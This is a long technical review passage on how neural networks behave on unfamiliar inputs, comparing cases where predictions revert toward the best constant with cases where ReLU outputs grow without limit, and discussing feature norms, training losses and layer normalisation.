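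All ten methods were well calibrated when the test data resembled the training data, and all became highly overconfident on many of the shifted datasets. This is consistent with the rising spread that Kang and colleagues found, because the errors can grow faster than the spread. Even a network that reverted fully to the constant would sometimes have been overconfident. In one of the benchmark's tests, a network learns to count cells from images that contain 50 to 150 of them, and is then tested on images that contain 1 to 200. If every count is equally common, the best constant prediction for the training data has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 29. Its 90% interval runs from roughly 52 to 148 cells, which covers slightly less than half of the test images. In this test the labels change along with the images, whereas Kang and colleagues' hypothesis assumes that the labels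 do not change much.

With only a few input variables, the spread may not widen at all. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, trained a network with the Gaussian likelihood loss on a problem with one input variable. Beyond the training range, the network extended the trend it had learned, and its predicted spread stayed narrow as its predictions moved away from the truth. To correct this, their method measures how far an input is from the training data and gradually replaces the network's prediction with a fixed distribution as that distance grows. By default, the fixed distribution is a Gaussian with the mean and variance of the network's predictions on the training data, which is close to the best constant.

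These results don't refute Kang and colleagues, who restrict their hypothesis to high-dimensional inputs such as images. In their 2026 discussion of the experiments, Rocha and colleagues likewise accept reversion as a real exception to their own account, in which networks diverge far from the data. But their own networks were small and mostly had one input variable, so their paper does not replicate the image experiments.

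### Comparing losses by how well they flag unfamiliar images

Kang and colleagues used a different task for each loss, so their experiments do not show which loss makes a given classifier revert most reliably. Two comparisons from 2026 come closer because they change the loss while keeping the task and the network's basic design fixed, but they measure detection rather than distance to the constant.

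Zhan and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with six losses, five times each, and tested them on two sets of unfamiliar images. CIFAR-100 contains similar photographs of other kinds of object, and SVHN contains images of house numbers, which look quite different. The table gives the AUROC with entropy as the score, and the standard deviation over the five runs.

| Training loss | CIFAR-100 photographs | House numbers |
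|---|---|---|
| Generative cross-entropy | 87.2 ± 0.1 | 94.9 ± 1.3 |
| Brier score | 86.8 ± 0.2 | 93.8 ± 0.5 |
| Absolute error on probabilities | 86.2 ± 0.2 | 91.6 ± 1.0 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 86.6 ± 0.6 | 90.4 ± 2.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 86.2 ± 0.5 | 88.4 ± 3.4 |
| Focal loss | 86.4 ± 0.6 | 87.6 ± 3.2 |

On the similar photographs, the losses differ by about one percentage point. On the house numbers, the Brier score beats ordinary cross-entropy by 5.4 points, even though both have the same best constant. The gap is about three and a half times its standard error, but there were only five runs per loss. The results with cross-entropy also varied much more from run to run. Zhan and colleagues report that in some runs the network gave highly confident labels to house numbers that resembled none of its ten classes. The loss therefore seems to affect both which constant is best and how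 reliably the network becomes less certain on unfamiliar images. The results for focal loss and cross-entropy are too close and too variable for these runs to show whether the two losses differ.

AUROC measures how well entropy separates house numbers from familiar photographs, not how close the predictions come to the constant. For balanced classes, the KL distance to an even split equals log 10 minus the entropy, so ranking images by entropy is the same as ranking them by distance, but AUROC uses only the order. A network that gave its top class 99.9% on every familiar photograph and 99% on every house number would have an AUROC of 100%, even though its predictions had hardly moved towards the constant. Another network could give nearly even predictions for most house numbers and have a lower AUROC because it was also unsure about some familiar photographs.

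The other comparison found smaller differences. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, trained ResNet-18 networks with cross-entropy and three other losses on three datasets, again with five runs each. Prototype loss draws each image towards a learned point for its class. Triplet loss makes images of the same class lie closer together than images of different classes. Average precision loss rewards ranking the members of each class above all other images.

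On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy had the lowest AUROC for very different images, at 91.0%, but the best loss, average precision, reached only 92.3%. Cross-entropy's results varied by about half a point between runs, far less than in Zhan and colleagues' test on house numbers, perhaps partly because Genç and colleagues averaged over four sets of very different images, which reduces the effect of a bad result on any one of them. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, cross-entropy had the highest AUROC, at 83.5% on similar images and 91.2% on very different ones. Triplet loss had the lowest, at 74.4% and 84.7%, and also classified familiar images much less accurately.

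Triplet loss, like generative cross-entropy, has no unique best constant. If a network gave every image the same position, all the distances would be zero, and the loss would equal its fixed margin whatever the position. Yet on CIFAR-10, triplet loss had the highest AUROC of the four losses for similar images, 88.9%.

The triplet result also came from a different kind of score. Genç and colleagues scored cross-entropy networks by their entropy, and triplet networks by the distance from each image to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation, so they describe their results as comparisons of loss and score together. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) found that the best score depends on the representation a network has learned and on how severe the shift is.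 It also cites a study by Krumpl and colleagues of 56 ImageNet networks trained with different recipes, in which none of 21 scores was best for every network. A ranking of losses by entropy might therefore change under another score.

Researchers disagree on which images count as very different. Zhan and colleagues class the house numbers as far from CIFAR-10, as does the OpenOOD benchmark that Genç and colleagues used. But Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured the distances with CLIP, a network that relates images to text, and placed the house numbers in the middle of their range.

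## Why network outputs fall back on the constant

According to Kang and colleagues, network outputs revert toward a constant because the part of the calculation that depends on the image shrinks as the image becomes less like the training data. The rest depends only on numbers fixed by training, mainly the biases, and these alone produce an output close to the best constant prediction.

Suppose a classifier has three classes that make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the training labels, and the biases in its last layer are the logarithms of those shares: −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30. Softmax undoes the logarithms, so the biases alone would give 70%, 20% and 10%, which is the best constant prediction under cross-entropy. For one input, the rest of the network adds a signal of −1, 4 and 0 to the three logits. The table shows how the prediction changes as that signal weakens.

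| Strength of the signal | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2% | 97% | 1% |
| Half | 21% | 74% | 5% |
| A quarter | 46% | 46% | 8% |
| A tenth | 61% | 29% | 10% |
| Zero | 70% | 20% | 10% |

The prediction moves from near-certainty about class 2 to the label marginal, and the top class changes at about a quarter of full strength. A weaker response to unfamiliar inputs is enough to produce this shift, without a separate mechanism for detecting them.

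### How the signal gets lost

The unit in the first section has weights 3 and −4 and a bias of 0.5, so it turns the inputs 2 and 1 into 2.5. The inputs 4 and 3 are both larger, but their weighted sum is 12 − 12 = 0, which leaves only the bias. This happens because the unit's output depends only on the part of the input that lies along the direction (3, −4), and (4, 3) is at right angles to it.

A layer's weight matrix holds the weights of many such units, so it could respond to many directions. Kang and colleagues observe that in trained networks it often responds strongly to only a few, and that the features of the training images lie mostly along those few. This makes sense because each training example changes a unit's weights by a multiple of the features the unit received, so training does not build up weights along directions those features lack.

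The features of an unfamiliar image lie partly outside the directions a layer responds to, so the layer passes on less of them. The next layer receives a weaker signal, which may again lie partly outside the directions it responds to. If each of five layers passed on half as much of its input as it does for a familiar image, the final signal would be 1/32 (about 3%) as strong as it is for a familiar image.

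Each layer adds its bias in full, however weak the signal has become, and later layers process these biases like any other activations. Once the signal is gone, the output therefore reflects the biases of several layers. Kang and colleagues call this output the "accumulation of model constants".

### Measuring each step

Kang and colleagues looked for these steps in two small networks. They tested a four-layer MNIST network on rotated digits and a CIFAR-10 ResNet20 on noisy photographs.

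To measure the signal, they multiplied the features φ entering a layer by the layer's weight matrix W, then divided the average squared length of Wφ on shifted images by its average on training images. They report a consistent fall in this ratio only for the later layers, where the ratio fell as the rotation or noise increased and the fall was larger in each successive layer.

They also checked whether the features were moving away from the directions the weights respond to. A singular value decomposition lists a matrix's input directions in order of how much the matrix stretches them. They kept the top directions and calculated the share of the features' squared length that lay along them. For example, if a matrix responded only to the first of two features, and the features had values 4 and 3, the share would be 16/25, or 64%. The share fell in both networks as the shift grew.

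The biases were tested by setting the signal Wφ to zero at one of the final layers and letting the remaining layers run as usual. The output closely matched the best constant, both for a classifier trained with cross-entropy and for a model trained with squared error to predict rewards. The reward model is better evidence because its best constant is far from zero, so small outputs alone would not match it.

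The same trends appeared in a much larger network, a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and artistic renditions. Kang and colleagues also trained versions of the MNIST network and AlexNet, an older convolutional network, with batch normalisation, with layer normalisation, and with neither. Batch normalisation rescales each activation using statistics from many training examples, while layer normalisation uses the other activations for the same input. All the versions behaved similarly, so the shrinking does not seem to depend on normalisation, although normalisation layers do affect whether outputs can grow without limit.

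Two known exceptions to reversion also fit the mechanism. Digits altered to mislead the classifier had longer feature vectors than the original digits in every layer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the alteration pushes an image towards the directions the weights respond to. In the age estimator, impulse noise lengthened the feature vectors at one layer, while blur, which does lead to reversion, shortened them.

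These results show that shorter features and reversion occur together. To show that one causes the other, the researchers would have had to change the length of the features directly and check whether the predictions changed too.

### What the theory proves

Kang and colleagues also analyse the mechanism mathematically, in networks simple enough for proofs. The networks have L layers with ReLU activations and no biases:

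f(x) = W_L σ(W_{L−1} … σ(W₂ σ(W₁x)) … )

where σ is the ReLU. There are only two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and the sign of f(x) is the predicted label. The loss is exponential, exp(−y f(x)), and the inputs have length at most 1. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

The product y f(x) is the margin, which is positive when the prediction is right and larger the further f(x) is on the correct side of zero. Earlier work showed that if gradient flow drives the training loss to zero, the weights grow without limit but their direction converges. That direction is a candidate solution to the problem of finding the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

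This implies that familiar inputs have fairly long features. If the layers after a certain point can stretch a vector by a factor of at most C₀, an output of size 1 needs features of length at least 1/C₀ at that point. Kang and colleagues prove a version of this for new inputs from the training distribution, given enough training data.

Small weights also favour matrices that respond to few directions. The proof, adapted from work by Timor, Vardi and Shamir, starts from a shallow network that already fits the data. A deeper network could copy it and use the extra layers only to pass on its output, which takes little weight. The solution with the smallest weights can use no more weight than this copy, so it has little left for any but the strongest directions. Kang and colleagues conclude that in deep, wide networks each matrix is nearly rank one, meaning it responds almost entirely to a single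 direction.

Their theorem for unfamiliar inputs assumes that, at some layer, the features' component along this one direction has an average length of at most ε. The average size of the final output is then at most about

C₀(ε + C₂^(−1/L) √((L+1)/L))

where C₂ is another constant. Kang and colleagues read this as saying that outputs collapse when features miss the narrow direction. The formula does not establish that. As L grows, the second term in the brackets approaches 1, so even with ε = 0 the bound approaches C₀. And C₀ cannot be less than 1, because the network has to turn inputs of length at most 1 into outputs of size at least 1. The bound therefore allows an unfamiliar input to produce an output as large as the margin that the training examples need.

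The final statement of the rank-one argument also wrongly omits a factor of √2 that appears in the derivation. With that factor restored, a matrix may have two equally strong directions. One would expect two, because ReLU blocks negative numbers, so passing on a number that can have either sign takes two units, one for each sign. The theory gives a good reason for trained weights to respond to few directions, but the evidence that the signal shrinks comes from the experiments. The idea that unfamiliar features miss those directions is also a hypothesis in the paper, based on training never using such inputs.

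Kang and colleagues prove that a single bias added to the final output ends up proportional to the sum of the labels over the margin points, the training examples with the smallest margin. If these have the same mix of labels as the whole training set, the bias points towards the best constant.

If healthy is coded as +1 and tumour as −1 in the earlier example of 90 healthy scans and 10 with a tumour, the best constant under exponential loss is ½ log(0.9/0.1), or about 1.1. If the margin points were nine healthy scans and one tumour, their labels would add up to 8 and the bias would be positive, like the best constant. But the margin points are the hardest cases to classify, and they could just as well be five of each, in which case their labels would add up to zero and the bias would favour neither class. Even in the favourable case, the result fixes only the sign of the bias. The weights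 and the bias keep growing as training continues, so the bias does not settle at 1.1.

### How the constant gets into the biases

The proof does not explain why the accumulated biases in real networks match the constant so closely, but the way training begins offers a more direct explanation. If a network starts with very small weights and trains with squared error, its outputs are initially close to zero, and each example pulls the output layer's bias towards that example's label. The average pull is towards the mean label, which is the best constant. The pull on the other weights is less consistent because it also depends on each example's features, and examples with different labels often pull in opposite directions.

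Rubruck and colleagues prove a version of this for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by successive weight matrices without any activation function. Such a network can only represent a linear function, but it learns in distinct stages, as larger networks do. Earlier work had shown that it learns the patterns linking inputs to labels one at a time, strongest first. The strength of each pattern is a singular value of the matrix of correlations between inputs and labels.

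A bias works like an extra input that always equals 1, so it gives all examples something in common. Suppose there are eight inputs, each with a 1 in a different position and zeros elsewhere. The table of dot products between them has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adding the constant input raises every entry by 1. The direction shared by all eight examples then has a strength (an eigenvalue) of 9, while every other direction stays at 1. In a two-layer network, the speed of learning depends on the square root of the eigenvalue, so the bias makes the network learn the shared pattern three times as fast. This pattern links the average input to the average label, which is the best constant prediction under squared error.

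Rubruck and colleagues proved that the network learns this pattern fastest whenever both the inputs and the labels meet two conditions. The similarities between examples must all be positive, and each example must have the same total similarity to the whole dataset. Real images do not meet these conditions exactly, but their convolutional networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 still passed close to the constant early in training.

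They also found that a bias in the output layer drives the network towards the constant more strongly than a bias in the first layer. The output-layer bias changes the output directly, while the first-layer bias affects it only through the next layer's weights, which are small at the start of training.

Networks can learn the constant first even if they have no biases. Rubruck and colleagues trained convolutional networks without biases on eight classes of MNIST digits, and the outputs still moved to the constant early in training. This early move disappeared when the team placed each class in its own region of a larger image, so that digits of different classes no longer overlapped. Ordinary digits overlap so much that the average image acts as a bias. The researchers found similar correlations in CIFAR-10 and in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits.

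For unfamiliar inputs, though, the average training image is a poor substitute for a bias. In a linear network without biases, the constant's contribution to the output is proportional to the overlap between the input and the average training input. If they don't overlap, the contribution is zero, and the classifier in the opening example would give each class 33% instead of 70%, 20% and 10%. So a network without biases can learn the constant first and still not fall back on it when an input is unfamiliar.

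Even if a network learns the constant early, its biases may not still hold it at the end of training. When cross-entropy is at its minimum, the predicted probabilities match the label frequencies on average over the training set, but many combinations of weights and biases can produce that match. Kang and colleagues set the signal to zero in trained networks and recovered the constant, which is the evidence that it survives training.

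### Do unfamiliar inputs have smaller features?

Researchers on out-of-distribution detection had noticed related patterns before the reversion hypothesis was proposed. Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that the features of unfamiliar inputs cluster around a single point, as one would expect if the signal disappears and leaves only the biases, which are the same for every input. They used the distance from that point to detect unfamiliar inputs. *T2FNorm* (2023) describes it as a general finding that familiar images have a larger feature norm, the length of the feature vector in the layer before the logits. Its explanation is that an active ReLU unit indicates some feature of the training images, and unfamiliar images contain fewer of those features.

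In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) used ordinary cross-entropy to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with only two features before the last layer so that they could plot each image as a point on a plane. The house numbers from SVHN gathered near the origin, while the CIFAR-10 photographs lay further out. They argue that logit normalisation, a training method that divides the logits by their length, pulls features towards the origin even more strongly.

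Ding and colleagues also measured the last layer's biases in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two versions of ImageNet. The bias vector was between 0.05 and 0.35 long, about 2–4% of the greatest length the weight matrix can give a feature vector of length 1. Small biases are enough for these datasets because their classes are balanced or nearly so, and an even split needs only a weak signal and no biases. For the scans with a 90/10 split, the two biases would need to differ by 2.2, which requires a bias vector at least 1.55 long. Measurements on balanced data cannot show whether a network learns biases that large when the classes are unbalanced.

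Other results are harder to reconcile with the idea that features shrink on unfamiliar inputs. In *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022) also trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, but with its usual 512 features. Images of house numbers produced small feature norms in every block of layers except the last, where the norms were large and hard to distinguish from those of familiar photographs. Scene photographs with a lot of fine detail had larger norms than normal in the early blocks, but their norms shrank in the deeper ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that early blocks respond to edges, which any detailed image contains, while deeper blocks respond to whole objects.

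One of their experiments comes close to changing the length of the features by hand. They replaced only the norm of the last block's features with the norm from the block before, and recalculated the logits. The average AUROC of the top probability over six sets of unfamiliar images rose from 91.9% to 94.7%. So the length of the features affects the network's confidence, and in this network the last block partly undoes the earlier shrinking.

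Yu and colleagues argue that batch normalisation in the last block of a ResNet can enlarge the activations of unfamiliar images because of where it is placed. The block adds its output to its input, and normalisation usually comes just before this addition. When they moved it to the start of the block, the average AUROC of their feature-norm score rose from 94.4% to 95.9%. Kang and colleagues found that normalisation made little difference, but they tested it in networks without such additions, so the two results do not conflict.

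The strongest evidence against a general rule that unfamiliar inputs have smaller feature norms comes from larger networks. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) studied 44 ImageNet models, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. For a range of these models, feature norms tended to be larger on NINCO, a set of natural photographs screened to exclude ImageNet classes, than on ImageNet photographs. This held with or without pretraining on a larger dataset. They argue that earlier reports of smaller norms relied mostly on simple networks trained for unusually long.

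Synthetic images still tended to have small feature norms. Müller and Hein found this while studying the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from the average features of the nearest class, adjusted for how much the features normally vary. In many models, images with small feature norms had a small distance and so passed as familiar. The method failed to detect 10 of 17 kinds of very simple image, such as noise or a single colour, with SwinV2-B, a vision transformer, and 14 with a transformer from the CLIP family. After the researchers rescaled all feature vectors to the same norm, it detected all 17 with both models. So noise and blank images, the inputs least like photographs, tend to fit the mechanism better than natural photographs of unfamiliar objects.

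A large feature norm does not rule out reversion. Kang and colleagues measured the length of Wφ, after the layer's weights are applied, whereas Müller and Hein measured the length of φ, before the weights. For example, the unit with weights 3 and −4 has a weighted sum of 2 for the inputs 2 and 1, but 0 for the longer input vector of 4 and 3. Similarly, an unfamiliar photograph can have long features and still produce a weak signal in the logits if those features point in directions that the last layer ignores.

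SwinV2-B's predictions suggest that something like this is possible. Müller and Hein set a threshold on the top probability that 95% of ImageNet photographs exceeded. Only 48% of the NINCO photographs exceeded it, so the model was often less confident about unfamiliar objects, but not reliably so. Müller and Hein do not report how far the logits shrank or how close the predictions came to the best constant, so their results are stronger evidence against using feature norms as a general sign of unfamiliarity than against reversion itself.

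## When network outputs grow without limit instead

A network's output reverts to the best constant prediction when the signal from the input fades and only the biases are left. But if an input moves away from the training data in a direction the network responds to, the signal grows instead. The weighted sums inside the network keep increasing while the biases stay the same, and the output moves further and further from that prediction.

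### A patchwork of linear pieces

Consider a network with one input, x, and two ReLU units, whose output is

f(x) = −0.5 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

When x is below 0, both units give zero, and so does the network. Between 0 and 1, only ReLU(x) is active, and the output is −0.5x. Above 1, both units are active, and the output is −0.5x + (x − 1) = 0.5x − 1. The graph therefore has three straight pieces, which meet where a unit switches on. No unit switches on or off above 1, so the last piece keeps its slope however large x gets, even if the training data stop at 3.

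Larger networks have more pieces. With several inputs, the pieces are regions with flat sides, and within each region the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, point out that this description also covers networks with convolutions, residual connections and pooling. The number of regions is finite, and each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A straight path from the origin therefore can't re-enter a region it has left. After a finite number of crossings, the path stays in one region, and from there on the output changes at a constant rate with distance.

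### What each loss makes of the same line

The loss determines what the number 0.5x − 1 means. Under squared error, it is the prediction. In a two-class classifier trained with cross-entropy, it could be the amount by which one logit exceeds the other. In a network trained with the Gaussian likelihood loss, it could be the logarithm of the standard deviation. The predicted spread then grows exponentially if the line slopes upwards and shrinks towards zero if it slopes downwards.

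| Input x | Squared error: prediction | Softmax: probability of the class | Gaussian: spread if the line rises | Gaussian: spread if it falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 98% | 55 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 9 | 99.99% | 8,103 | 0.00012 |

Of these, a vanishing spread gives by far the highest loss under the network's own loss function. If the predicted mean is off by 3 at x = 20, the squared error is 9, but the Gaussian loss divides that by the tiny variance and comes to about 590 million. A classifier that gives 99.99% to the wrong class at the same point has a cross-entropy of only about 9.

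Transforming the labels also affects how large the predictions get. If the hospital from the earlier section had trained its network on the logarithms of the stays, it would have to exponentiate the output to get days. An output of 4 would become 55 days, and an output of 9 would become 8,103 days, or about 22 years.

When x is below 0, the output of this network stays at zero no matter how negative x gets, so the same weights can produce unlimited growth in one direction and a constant output in the other.

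### Softmax confidence far from the data

Hein and colleagues proved that unlimited growth is what to expect from a ReLU classifier in almost every direction. In a region that extends forever, the logit of class k is vₖ · x + aₖ, where vₖ is a list of weights and aₖ is a constant. Multiplying the input by a factor α changes the logit to

α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

The constants stay the same, while the part that depends on the input grows in proportion to α. The class with the largest vₖ · x therefore leads every other class by a growing margin, and its softmax probability approaches 100%.

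The theorem holds for almost any input x, except at exact ties between classes. It also requires that no two classes have identical weights within any region. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it, unless the output is constant. The two-unit network above violates it for inputs below 0, where both classes have zero weights and the probability stays at 50%.

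Dividing all the logits by a fixed number, a common correction for overconfidence, cannot prevent high confidence far from the training data, because a larger α offsets the division. Hein and colleagues conclude that only a change of architecture can. They contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs near the training examples. Far from those examples, radial basis function networks assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes.

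To measure how much scaling produces high confidence, Hein and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and ResNets on three other datasets, then multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the top probability reached 99.9%. Most of the resulting images had pixel values above the allowed maximum, so they also clipped the values back into the valid range and counted how many images still had a top probability above 95%. The table also gives the average top probability for ordinary test images and for noise they had smoothed but not scaled up.

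| Training data | Test images | Smoothed noise | Median factor for 99.9% | Above 95% after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99% | 46% | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| House numbers | 98% | 72% | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 83% | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75% | 61% | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The clipped images show that a network can be highly confident on meaningless inputs even when every pixel value is valid. Scaling uniform noise by 8.1 and then clipping it sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, leaving a mostly white image with scattered darker specks. This image is no more like a photograph than the original noise.

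Even training a network to give uncertain predictions on noise did not remove the growth. This training raised the median factor to about 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST, while the factor stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

### How soon the straight line begins

The theorem describes the limit, which might lie far beyond any input a system will receive. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that predictions start to follow a straight line almost at the edge of the training data. They trained ReLU networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range. R², the share of the variation that a fit accounts for, was always above 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect line.

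They also proved a convergence rate for two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared error, using neural tangent kernel theory, which describes infinitely wide networks trained in infinitely small steps. Along any direction from the origin, the slope of the output approaches a fixed value, and the difference between the slope and that value shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin.

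A ReLU network can extrapolate correctly only if the true function is close to a straight line along each direction. In Xu and colleagues' tests, networks did well on linear functions but failed on quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. Even for a linear function, the training data have to cover every direction. The error was much larger when some input variables were only positive in training, or when one was constant. Xu and colleagues compare this to an image collection that lacks some combinations of features because camels appear only in deserts.

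Rocha and colleagues separate the requirement that the network be able to represent the true function from the requirement that the data be enough to identify it. A ReLU network trained on |x| on both sides of zero extrapolates it with almost no error, because the data cover both of the function's straight pieces. A network could also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but it would not learn the other forty-seven from training on three.

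A network's predictions far from its training data also depend on its activation function. Rocha and colleagues trained networks with 64 hidden units to compute x² from examples between −3 and 3. Above x = 3, the ReLU network's output roughly followed the line 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6, where the correct answer is 36. With sigmoid units, which level off in both directions, the output flattened at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. If the training inputs were evenly spread, the best constant prediction under squared error is the average of x² over the range, which is 3. The sigmoid network's output stayed bounded but settled at around seven times that value.

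The third network used GELU, an activation function common in transformers. A GELU unit behaves like a smoothed ReLU, with output that grows for large positive inputs and approaches zero for large negative ones. A unit with a positive input weight is therefore active on the right, and a unit with a negative input weight is active on the left. The trained network had 34 units with positive weights and 30 with negative ones. Its output rose in both directions, with slopes of 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. It gave about 1,100 at x = 200 and about 1,180 at x = −200, while the correct answer at both is 40,000.

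Rocha and colleagues repeated the GELU test with networks of 4 to 128 units, and the outputs of 14 out of 15 networks grew on both sides. In the exception, every input weight was positive, so the output on the left approached a constant, the final bias.

Networks can sometimes also extrapolate curved functions correctly. *Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) proves this for very smooth functions of many variables in which the later variables matter less and less. The training inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the test inputs can come from a wider range, whose width depends on how smooth the function is. As the number of training examples grows, the error on the wider range shrinks towards zero. The theorem covers the best-fitting member of a specially constructed family of tanh networks, so it does not guarantee the same result for every network trained in practice.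 But the paper reports a similar pattern for an ordinary fully connected network that learned a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing. Its error outside the training range fell with more data, though more slowly than its error inside.

### Why images often behave differently

In Hein and colleagues' table, the average top probability was lower for unscaled smoothed noise than for ordinary test images on all four datasets, as the reversion hypothesis predicts. The same networks became almost fully confident once the noise was bright enough. The two results are compatible because they involve different ways of moving away from the training data.

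Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image cannot keep growing in one direction. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their theorem does not directly apply to images. Doubling the brightness of a photograph also pushes many pixels to the maximum, after which further brightening changes the pattern as well as the brightness.

Most corruptions don't scale an image up. Blur removes detail, rotation moves pixels, and noise adds a random pattern. In high dimensions, a random pattern is nearly at right angles to any particular direction. The cosine similarity between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Between a random direction and a fixed one in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, its typical size is 1/√3072, or about 0.018. Noise as strong as the image would therefore typically add less than 2% of the image's length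 along any direction chosen in advance, including the few directions to which a layer responds strongly.

With a single input variable, an input can be far from the training data only if its value is much larger or smaller, and those are the inputs that make network outputs grow. This is why experiments on small regression problems and on images so often seem to contradict each other.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, offer a related explanation of the image results. Their proof that outputs can grow without limit uses training inputs that all have positive cosine similarity with each other. They argue that such inputs are very unlikely in high dimensions, where most pairs have a similarity close to zero. That is true of random vectors centred on zero, but raw pixel values are never negative, so the similarity between two unprocessed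 images is never negative either. Two images of uniform random noise have a similarity of about 0.75. The argument is therefore more convincing for inputs centred before training.

An image model can still receive large input values. Ziomek and colleagues give the example of a robot arm controlled by a network that sets voltages from camera images. If the scene is brighter than anything in the training set, the network could output extreme voltages.

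### What layer normalisation guarantees

Layer normalisation, which many modern networks use, removes this kind of growth. It subtracts the average of a layer's activations from each activation, then divides by their standard deviation. The activations 2, 4 and 6 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do 200, 400 and 600. The next layer therefore receives numbers of the same overall size however much the input has grown.

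Ziomek and colleagues proved that infinitely wide, fully connected networks without layer normalisation, trained to convergence with squared error, produce outputs that grow without limit for some training sets. Adding a single layer-normalisation layer anywhere in the network keeps the output bounded for every training set and every input. Both results concern the average output over many random sets of starting weights.

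The proofs use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output for another. In this theory, the trained network's prediction is a weighted sum of the kernel values between the new input and each training example. These values grow with the size of the new input unless the network has layer normalisation, which bounds them and therefore the prediction.

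Ziomek and colleagues show that, even with layer normalisation, some weights that minimise the training loss allow arbitrarily large outputs. The theorem's guarantee therefore relies on gradient descent from random starting weights to avoid such solutions.

The limit can also be very loose. The formula in the paper grows with the square root of the largest label, which cannot be right, because doubling every label doubles the predictions. A corrected version of the argument gives

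M √(CN/λ)

where M is the size of the largest label, N is the number of training examples, C is the upper limit on the kernel, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the table of kernel values between training examples. Since C is never smaller than λ, this limit is always at least M√N. For the ten hospital patients, whose longest stay was 26 days, it would allow a forecast of 82 days or more, although the best constant under squared error is 5 days. The theorem rules out infinite outputs, but it does not imply that outputs return to the best constant.

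In small experiments with one input variable, Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on a sine wave, a straight line and a quadratic curve. Beyond the training data, networks without layer normalisation continued the trend from the edge of the data, while those with a normalisation layer anywhere in the network soon levelled off. Continuing the trend was correct for the straight line, and the researchers accept that bounded predictions can be wrong.

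Their test on protein data shows that levelling off can help. The task was to predict a measure of structural similarity from nine physical and chemical features of a protein. They trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square angstroms, tested on larger ones, and ran each method ten times.

| Method | R² on smaller proteins | R² on larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Network with layer normalisation | 0.59–0.60 | 0.50 |
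| Network without it | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost, a decision-tree method | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The methods performed almost equally well on proteins like those in the training data. On larger proteins, the network without layer normalisation made more extreme predictions, and its errors grew fastest with surface area. But avoiding extreme predictions cannot fully explain the layer-normalised network's advantage, because XGBoost's outputs are also bounded and it did worst.

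These results also show that the normalised networks had not reverted to predicting the best constant for every large protein. Always predicting the average of the test labels gives an R² of 0, and any other constant gives a lower score. The networks scored 0.50, so they were still getting a good deal of useful information from the features.

Ziomek and colleagues found that layer normalisation also helped networks estimate ages from unfamiliar faces. They trained on UTKFace portraits labelled White, Black, Asian or Indian and tested on those labelled "Others". They trained only a small network, which took its features from a pretrained ResNet. On the unfamiliar group, the R² was 0.47 with layer normalisation before the first hidden layer and 0.42 with it before every hidden layer. The network without it did clearly worse on that group, although all versions did about equally well on the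 familiar ones. Normalising only before the second hidden layer gave a smaller improvement, so the position of the layer mattered more here than in the protein test.

### Images that move predictions away from the constant

Image models tend not to diverge partly because pixel values are limited. But images within those limits can move predictions away from the constant. Kang and colleagues found this with digits altered to mislead a classifier and with portraits that had impulse noise.

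Random noise rarely lines up with the directions a network responds to, but someone who searches for such a direction can find one.

Hein and colleagues found the same when they searched near images of noise for similar images that would make the classifier more confident. On all four datasets, the average top probability rose to about 100%, although the images still showed nothing recognisable. A network's confidence can therefore be fairly low on noise on average but about 100% on particular noise images close by. Reversion is a tendency over many inputs, so it doesn't protect against someone choosing the input.

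Impulse noise can have this effect even when no one has chosen the input to produce it. Kang and colleagues guessed that noise raised the age estimates because the network mistook rough texture for wrinkles. If so, the noise strengthened a feature that the network had learned to use, and the estimate rose with that feature, much as the output of the two-unit network follows x. Blur would weaken the same feature, which fits the reversion on blurred portraits.

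### When a plausible constant hides the failure

Rocha and colleagues regard reversion and unlimited growth as two forms of the same failure. Whether a network falls back on an average of its training labels or continues its last straight piece, it is not computing the rule that links inputs to labels.

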